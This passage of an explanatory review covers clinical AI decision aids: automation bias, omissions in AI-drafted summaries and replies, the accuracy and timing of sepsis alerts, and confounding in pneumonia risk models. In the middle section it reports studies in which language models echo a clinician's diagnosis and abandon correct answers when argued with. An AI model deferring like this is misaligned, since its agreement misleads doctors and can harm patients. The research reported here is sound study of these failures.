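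If all three models share the error, there will be no warning. Suppose each fails to recognize one wrong recommendation in five. If their failures were independent, all three would miss the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). That would rise to 20%, no better than one model alone, if they always failed on the same cases. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Also, one of the three models, GPT-5.1, had generated the advice. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

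The researchers planted the errors in the model's advice, which probably made the raters' task easier, since GPT-5.1 may well have been able to recognize them as wrong. GPT-5.1 is more likely to be confident in a mistake of its own, and a rival trained on similar text may be too. A fairer test of the light would use mistakes that the advising model made unprompted.

The abstract also does not give separate results for good and bad advice, so it is unclear how the cues affected scores on the three cases with correct advice. The average gain of 7.6 points could mean that the cues raised scores by about 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice and made no difference on the others. But it could also mean that they raised scores by 20 points on the cases with flawed advice and lowered them by 4.8 on the others.

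The two possibilities would have different consequences in a hospital, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. With one wrong recommendation in ten, the first would still improve the average score, by about 1.5 points. The second would lower it:

$$0.1 \times 20 - 0.9 \times 4.8 \approx -2.3 \text{ points}$$

This colour scheme could make physicians perform worse when the advice is correct. Green requires complete confidence, so a correct recommendation rated 97% gets an orange light, and one rated slightly below ChatGPT's usual accuracy gets a red one. Physicians might then doubt good advice, as students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues seemed to when they saw percentages. The trial also combined the general accuracy figure with the light, so it is unclear which of them helped.

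### When the doctor's mistake comes back as the model's opinion

The physicians in the traffic-light trial all saw recommendations prepared in advance, so that their skill at writing prompts would not affect the results. In practice, a doctor who consults a chatbot decides what to tell it. While running study sessions, a member of Everett's team happened to notice in the transcripts that the model's analysis tended to resemble what the physician had already written.

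The researchers instructed the model to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. To see whether it did, they compared 29 cases in which the model had received those answers with 29 in which it had not. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases when it had received the answers and 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Nearly all the physicians agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses.

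Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up with simulations in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran 61 published case records from the New England Journal of Medicine 20 times each through 21 configurations of eight models. The model received the case alone, with an expert's notes that included the correct diagnosis, or with notes from an invented clinician who had not thought of it. When they included notes, they still instructed the model to do its own analysis.

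The models included the correct diagnosis in their lists an average of 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes, and 5.4 points less often with the misguided notes. The gain is larger than the loss, but some of it is of little use to doctors because the model is repeating a correct diagnosis they have already written down. The loss affects doctors who have missed the diagnosis and most need a second opinion.

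Losses also varied widely between models around the average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o, the model in the first Qazi trial, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without extra reasoning, and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at settings that let it reason longer.

The misguided notes also included proposals for tests and treatments, and doctors had rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal proposals in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Keeping only the proposals that a model repeated in more than half of its runs cut the average for potentially fatal ones from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful proposals. A hospital would have to run each question many times to use this filter, and it would not catch a harmful proposal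 that a model repeats consistently.

Lopez and colleagues then challenged the models' diagnoses, arguing for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86% | 46% |
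| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B-A3B-Thinking | 12% | 7% |

An ideal adviser would score near 100% in the first column and near 0% in the second, and none of these models does. GPT-4o changed its answer in response to nearly any argument, and GPT-5 with extra reasoning usually kept its answer even when the argument was correct.

The table helps to show how much a model's agreement is worth. Let *p* be the probability that the doctor's diagnosis is right before consulting the model, *a* the probability that the model agrees if the doctor is right, and *b* the probability that it agrees if the doctor is wrong. Once the model has agreed, the probability that the doctor is right is

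$$\frac{p \times a}{p \times a + (1-p) \times b}$$

If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an independent model might agree with 80% of the correct diagnoses and, by coincidence, with 5% of the wrong ones. Its agreement would then raise the probability that the doctor is right from 70% to 97%. GPT-4o's switching rates suggest that, after an argument, it might agree with 100% of correct diagnoses and 97% of wrong ones. Its agreement would then raise the probability only to 71%. The doctor would read the same reassuring answer in both cases and could not tell from one conversation which kind of agreement it was.

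No doctors took part in these simulations, so the results don't show how many physicians would accept a diagnosis the model echoed back to them. The arguments used were also stronger than a suspicion mentioned in passing. But the transcripts from Everett and colleagues show the same drift toward agreement in sessions with real physicians, who had only pasted in their answers.

Adding a sentence to the prompt can help. Lopez and colleagues tested three models with the clinician's notes beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". This recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misguided notes and preserved the accuracy gained from expert notes. But none of the prompts they tried consistently stopped GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal proposals, and one made it repeat more of them.

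They also recommend that doctors ask easily swayed models for a diagnosis before sharing their own. This keeps the doctor's opinion from influencing the model, but the doctor may then anchor on the model's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who began with the model scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who consulted it second. However, the model was usually right on those six cases, so anchoring on its answer would also have raised scores.

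A doctor could avoid both problems by writing down a diagnosis first and then giving the model only the facts of the case. That is easy with a written case, where someone else has chosen the facts, but with a real patient the doctor decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and which findings to mention. A doctor who suspects heartburn may never ask whether the pain spreads to the arm. The model may then agree with the diagnosis, even without seeing it, because it received only a description of heartburn.

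## AI-written summaries and replies: errors that reviewers sign

When a hospital uses a language model to summarize a patient's chart, the model determines which facts the doctor sees, unlike a chatbot, which works from the facts a doctor enters. A discharge summary may be all that a family doctor reads about a week in hospital. If it leaves out that the ward stopped a blood thinner because of a bleed, the family doctor may restart the drug. The summary is a decision aid even if it recommends nothing, because the next clinician acts on the facts it contains.

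Someone normally reviews and signs the draft first. The reviewer can catch a false statement by comparing the draft with the chart, but can catch an omission only by already knowing the missing fact or looking for it. Radiologists face a similar problem with cancers that software fails to mark, though they can see the whole image. *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation software, points out that deciding what a clinical record can safely omit takes judgment.

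### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors correct AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays. They chose 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's own doctors and one drafted by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inside the health record. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary, aiming to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (invented or erroneous statements).

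Residents changed 31.5% of the characters in the AI text and 44.8% of those in the physicians' text. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI drafts were better. But residents may also have changed less of the AI text because its fluency gave them less reason to look for mistakes.

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors on a ward, then compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They rated the AI versions as more complete. They saw no difference in confabulations in 129 comparisons, fewer in the physicians' version in 52, and fewer in the AI version in 19. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52.

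The attendings had therefore found errors that a resident had read and passed. They attributed many of these to awkward language and events in the wrong order. The order of events was a predictable weak point because GPT-4 wrote the final account largely from summaries of summaries. The models of the time could not process a whole chart at once, so the tool summarized each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and then summarized the changes from one day to the next. Newer models can process much more text at once and no longer need this workaround.

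Because the attendings compared versions rather than counting errors, the study does not show how many false statements the drafts contained or what share the residents removed. If an AI draft started with four errors and a physician's with two, and the residents removed half from each, the AI version would end up with more errors even though the residents had checked both equally well. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause, along with the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes and the study's tight time limits. They did not assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient.

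### Links from each statement to its source

After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI-written summary to the note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called a patient's narrowed aortic valve "severe" when it was "moderate". The links should help with errors like this, because a doctor who doubts the word can open the source and see the correct one.

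To catch an error, the doctor still has to doubt the particular word or check everything. If a summary contained 30 linked facts, a resident with three minutes would have six seconds for each. The source may also be wrong, because doctors often copy old passages into new notes without editing them. Links cannot reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence in the summary to attach a link to. NYU Langone planned a randomized trial of the summary tool's effect on note quality and charting time, but a trial that gives the tool to only some clinicians would not isolate the effect of the links.

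*OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that takes the opposite approach and lists facts from the chart that a summary may have left out. Two clinicians each reviewed its ten leading candidates for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. On average, both clinicians confirmed 2.84 omissions per summary, and at least one confirmed 5.64. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The list makes the reviewer's task much easier, because recognizing a missing fact takes less effort than thinking of it. But the reviewer also has to read the candidates that aren't real omissions, and the two clinicians agreed in rejecting more than four of every ten.

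### What models leave out

Nearly every summary in that test lacked something that two clinicians thought it should include, although an omission isn't necessarily dangerous. Studies that compare AI drafts with doctors' own summaries differ on which are more complete. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs and found the AI versions less complete and about equally correct. At NYU Langone, the AI versions were more complete, but residents had already edited them. The standard there also required a thorough account of the patient's arrival, treatment and condition at discharge. A summary could appear to cover all three and still leave out the stopped blood thinner, and an attending with ten minutes to read the chart might not notice.

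*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study of 100 hospital stays, found more errors in AI-written narratives than in physicians'. The extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies, and physicians were just as likely to include something the record did not support, according to the study as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Reviewers rated the potential for harm as low, at 0.84 out of 7 for AI and 0.36 for physicians. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that notes drafted by software from recorded consultations most often omitted normal findings, symptoms the patient had reported, and the patient's social circumstances and worries.

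The Stanford-led study *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the best-known figure on harmful omissions. It tested the advice that 31 language models gave on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers listed possible actions, about 42 on average, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Specialists rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it. Recommending a harmful action counted as an error of commission, and failing to recommend an appropriate one counted as an error of omission.

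Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites this as a share of all clinical errors, but omissions were only 50.2% of all the harmful errors that Wu and colleagues counted. The 76.6% is also partly due to the lists of actions, which offered more ways to omit something vital than to do something dangerous. If a program had picked actions at random, omissions would still have made up 63.9% of its severe errors, so the models' tendency to omit was real but smaller than the 76.6% suggests. In a 2026 revision, the researchers again found that omissions dominated, but added that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the model had implied it without stating it.

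This evidence shows that a safety review looking only for false or dangerous statements could miss most of the severe errors. The evidence concerns recommendations, so the 76.6% is not an error rate for summaries or letters.

### Leaving out what nobody asked for

The wording of the request can also make a model leave out something it would otherwise report. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short imaging scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can stop the heart). When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four language models mentioned the dangerous finding essentially every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

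The models understood the scenario, because they reported the same finding from the same text under the open instruction. They also completed the nodule work-up about nine times in ten, so they would have scored well on a test of the work-up alone. More capable models did not always do better. In a further test on 24 of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the second finding at least 83% of the time even under narrow instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at most 9% of the time. GPT-5 never did, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request were usable for the comparison.

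A doctor who asks for a work-up of a nodule would still expect to hear about a collapsed lung, so a model that leaves it out has not simply done as it was told. The models did do as they were told under another instruction in the study, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, which reduced reporting in the four original models to zero. People also make this kind of omission. Shin cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after a question that asked them to rule out melanoma. If a hospital's prompt asks for a concise account of a patient's pneumonia, the draft could leave out a nodule on the same scan, and a reviewer thinking only about pneumonia might not notice the omission.

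However, nobody in the study reviewed a draft. Shin, the sole author, constructed the scenarios and used language models to judge the answers. He also had a second model look for dangerous findings that GPT-4o mini's reports had left out. The second model found all of them in 24 scenarios and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 others that contained no second danger. This was an easy test because each scenario was short and had one obvious hazard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best automated checkers caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions in clinical notes.

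### What reviewers fail to put back

None of these figures shows how often a clinician would have restored the missing fact. Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four replies contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) as a stomach bug.

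In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each reviewed four flawed drafts and, on average, missed the errors in about two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. For each flawed draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error and between seven and nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited it and left the error in. A hospital that judged reviewers by how much they edit would have counted those physicians as careful. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts.

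All 20 physicians worked with drafts, so the experiment has no comparison with physicians who wrote replies unaided. Physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, between a quarter and a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The experiment included only four flawed drafts, too few to reveal a modest difference between the two rates. The omissions were also easier to notice than many in a hospital summary. The child's symptoms were in the message the physician was answering, and the advice about a stomach bug gave the physician something to disagree with, whereas a summary that leaves out an allergy offers neither clue.

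The same paper cites a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and it treats this as an optimistic upper limit. If a draft lacks 2.84 facts that belong in it, as in the OmitEHR result, and the reviewer restores half, the signed version still lacks about 1.4. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different documents and reviewers, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

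Clinicians can also leave out good suggestions that the software made. In a randomized study in the 2026 revision of their work, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write management plans, some with access to GPT-5.4. Access improved the plans, but the transcripts showed many appropriate recommendations from the model that the physicians had left out. A physician who writes the plan has to add each suggestion deliberately. When the model writes the draft, its text stays unless someone deletes it, so the same inattention would let more of the model's errors through and lose fewer of its good suggestions.

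Clinicians seem more selective in daily work than the physicians in the simulation were. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. Discarding a draft removes any false statements in it, but the clinician's own reply may still omit what the draft left out.

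A doctor who has treated the patient may also catch more errors than a resident who has ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart, and can add details that nobody wrote down. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind in which errors were rare and physicians reported less burnout. According to epocrates, 11 attending hospitalists received the drafts by email overnight for ten weeks and could use, edit or ignore them. But the safety results came from the physicians' own reports, which can include only the errors they noticed. To find the errors they missed, someone else would have to compare the signed summaries with the charts.

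## Sepsis alerts: late warnings and ignored alarms

A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else, whereas a drafted reply waits until a clinician opens it. When most alerts are false, staff may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. A correct alert can also be useless because it arrives after a doctor has started treatment. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had tested it independently, and later evaluations found many false alerts and many late ones.

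### How an alert works

Epic Systems supplies its sepsis model with the electronic health records it sells. The original version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It gives each piece of information a weight learned from past patients, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* lists demographic details, laboratory results, radiology and medication data among the inputs. At the University of Michigan's medical center, the model recalculated each patient's score every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more set off an alert, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. A hospital committee had picked 6 from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

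The hospital also decides who receives the alert, which may go to the bedside nurse, the doctor, or a rapid response nurse who reviews alerts from many patients and calls the doctor when one looks serious. Someone then has to examine the patient and judge whether an infection is likely. If it is, the team measures lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen), takes blood cultures to look for bacteria, and starts antibiotics and often fluid. An American quality measure called SEP-1 sets a time limit for each of these steps, and missing one makes the whole case count as a failure (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*). Doctors therefore have a strong reason to order tests as soon as they suspect sepsis, with or without an alert.

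### A thousand admissions at Michigan

By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The article also reports that Epic's internal documentation gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran what they described as the first independent test, published as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC across 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

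The table converts their counts into patients per 1,000 admissions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Patients without sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Two of every three patients with sepsis never set off an alert (sensitivity 33%), and staff had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis (positive predictive value 12%). The absence of an alert gave nurses almost no reason for reassurance, because about 5% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with nearly 7% of all patients.

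Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but about five of the 22 patients whom the model correctly flagged, so staff would have had to assess 38 patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. Fierce Healthcare quotes the researchers as saying that the model identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". The quote is easy to misread, because the 7% is a share of all patients with sepsis, not of those whom clinicians had missed.

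These figures count each patient once, however many times the score crossed the threshold. A nurse who reassessed patients every time it did would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong and colleagues inferred the risk of alert fatigue from the number of alerts and did not observe how staff responded, so these figures don't show how often nurses ignored alerts.

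Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning needed before use, and that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but it could only add to the 44 missed patients and would not change the AUROC. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis.

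The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three external evaluations and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with very large differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

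### Warnings that follow the doctor's suspicion

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly because they dated the start of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes them usually already suspects an infection, so the model's score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion, which can look like an early warning.

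| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The patient arrives with a mild fever | 3 |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures | 4 |
| 10:30 | The doctor orders an antibiotic | 4 |
| 10:40 | The model reads the order and sends an alert | 8 |
| 14:00 | The patient's organ function meets the formal definition of sepsis | 15 |

A researcher who counts every score before 14:00 will credit the model with more than three hours' warning. If the count stops at 10:00, when the doctor first acted, the same case is a miss, because the highest score by then was 4, below the threshold of 6. The second method better shows whether the alert could have helped this patient.

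Kamran and colleagues applied both methods to 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluid, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Each evaluation used the highest score the patient had reached by a given point.

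| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first order, whichever came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row looks excellent, but it includes scores from patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. In the last row, the alerts were no better than picking patients at random, since 5% of the alerts were correct and about 5% of the patients had sepsis.

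The Epic model's use of doctors' orders explains only part of the fall in its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information is available early in a hospital stay, so prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The drop was 0.15 for Epic's model and 0.09 for the simple one, and the use of orders might account for the difference of about 0.06.

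The cut-off may also have been too strict. Lactate was the first order in nearly half of the hospitalizations with sepsis, and doctors sometimes measure it without suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluid as signs of recognition, the AUROC was 0.55. Using each patient's highest score could also help explain the below-chance result, because many patients without sepsis had days in which to reach a high score, while those with sepsis often had only a few hours before the first order. Even so, an AUROC of 0.55 is poor for a model meant to warn doctors before they act.

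Results were similar in the emergency departments of the county hospitals in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, where the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. Even a few hours' warning of the formal onset might not be enough. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that developers often use to train these models. An alert four hours before the patient met that definition would come three hours after the average time the clinicians chose.

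### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, addressed criticisms of the original such as its use of antibiotics as an input, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites.

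It also did much better at predicting sepsis before clinicians acted. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning time before such an order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

But better ranking did not remove the false alerts. Wong and colleagues compared the sites by using, for each one, the threshold that found 60% of its patients with sepsis. This produced about 25 true alerts and 165 false ones per 1,000 patients at Michigan, and about 11 true and 40 false at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have had far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

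The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the patients with sepsis. If the model found 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

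Results for whole hospital stays can still overstate how useful the alerts are to a nurse, who responds to them one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported an AUROC of 0.86 for the revised model when each hospitalization counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction was counted separately. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

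Hospitals can reduce the number of sepsis alerts by silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, or while the patient is being treated. This spares nurses repeated interruptions about the same patient, but the remaining alerts are no more likely to be correct.

More fundamentally, nobody can count the patients whom both the model and the doctors missed. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore counts as not having it, and the model's failure to send an alert counts as correct. A false alert can also count as correct if it prompts a doctor to take cultures and give antibiotics to someone whose organs are failing for another reason, since that patient may then meet the definition. Sepsis rates did not change when the four health systems switched models, which is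 mildly reassuring, although the old version was already sending alerts.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organizations still used the original.

### Two systems with better outcomes

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Two university teams have reported fewer deaths with their own sepsis alerts: the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins and COMPOSER at the University of California San Diego. According to Wong and colleagues (2026), the revised Epic model's AUROC is generally lower than those reported for TREWS and COMPOSER.

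TREWS prompts a doctor or other prescriber to open a page in the health record and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, reported that clinicians at the hospitals studied evaluated 89% of the alerts, even though they confirmed only 38% of those they evaluated.

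*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined deaths among patients monitored by a sepsis alert system, which covered 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, which excludes the most obvious cases where an alert merely follows treatment. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

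Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it shows how prompt responses differed from slow ones, not how care with TREWS differed from care without it. The patients whose alerts were answered promptly may also have differed from the others. A doctor can quickly confirm sepsis in someone with a high fever and an infected wound, but may hesitate over a confused old man with a normal temperature, who could be more likely to die even with prompt treatment. A ward where nobody answers for three hours may be short-staffed, which could harm patients in other ways. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the record, and the estimates for the AI Clinician's dosing advice have the same limitation.

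COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, alerts the nurse in the emergency department. If a patient differs too much from those in its training data, the model labels the case indeterminate instead of giving a score, which is a form of selective prediction. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared the 705 days before its introduction with the 145 days after at two emergency departments. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, mortality in the second period was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share of patients who received all the recommended early care rose by 5 percentage points.

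This design includes patients whether or not the nurse responded, so it avoids comparing prompt responders with slow ones. But anything else that changed over the same period could have affected the result, and the earlier period included waves of COVID-19. The alerts may also have led doctors to identify and treat milder cases of sepsis, which would have raised the average survival rate in the second period even if the alerts saved nobody. The analysis adjusted for several differences between the periods, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because the study covered only 145 days of alerts and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

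MetroHealth tested Epic's original model in a randomized trial, which can deal with most of these objections. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care with or without an alert to the doctor and a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 without. A mediocre model can therefore speed up treatment if a second person is assigned to follow up its alerts, at least in an emergency department. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the Epic model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Nguyen and colleagues report faster antibiotics with Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output before anyone contacts the doctor.

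### An accurate aid that doctors stopped opening

False alarms are only one reason clinicians stop using an aid. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, which gives advice based on several language models, in a busy emergency department for four weeks. SHAKED is not a sepsis alert, and doctors had to open it themselves. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

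The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED also fell by 28% with each hour of a shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who consulted it for half of their patients at the start of a shift would consult it for about a fifth four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but hours worked are not a measure of tiredness. Doctors may have had fewer new patients to think about later in the shift, or more tasks the aid couldn't help with. They were more likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation, which suggests they were choosing when it was worth the time. Fatigue within a shift also can't explain why use declined from one week to the next.

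Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours both in the unit with SHAKED and in a parallel unit without it. By the end of the study, doctors were not opening SHAKED's advice for most patients, so the equal stays are little evidence of how the advice could affect patients whose doctors read it.

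## Pneumonia risk and treatment choice: when outcomes conceal the error

Antibiotic orders made the original Epic model look better than it was, because its score rose after doctors had recognized sepsis. Past treatment can also mislead a model by making a condition look less dangerous than it is. In the 1990s, researchers found that a program trained on the records of pneumonia patients had learned to predict a lower risk of death for those with asthma. Comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes could not expose the error, because the patients with asthma had died less often.

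### How asthma came to look protective

The program came from a project that tested whether machine learning could help decide which patients with pneumonia to admit to hospital. Researchers trained several kinds of program to predict each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. Neural networks were the most accurate. They have so many interacting weights that people can't easily tell how they reach a prediction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one set of records, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

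Another method was less accurate but produced rules that anyone could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account, reports that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

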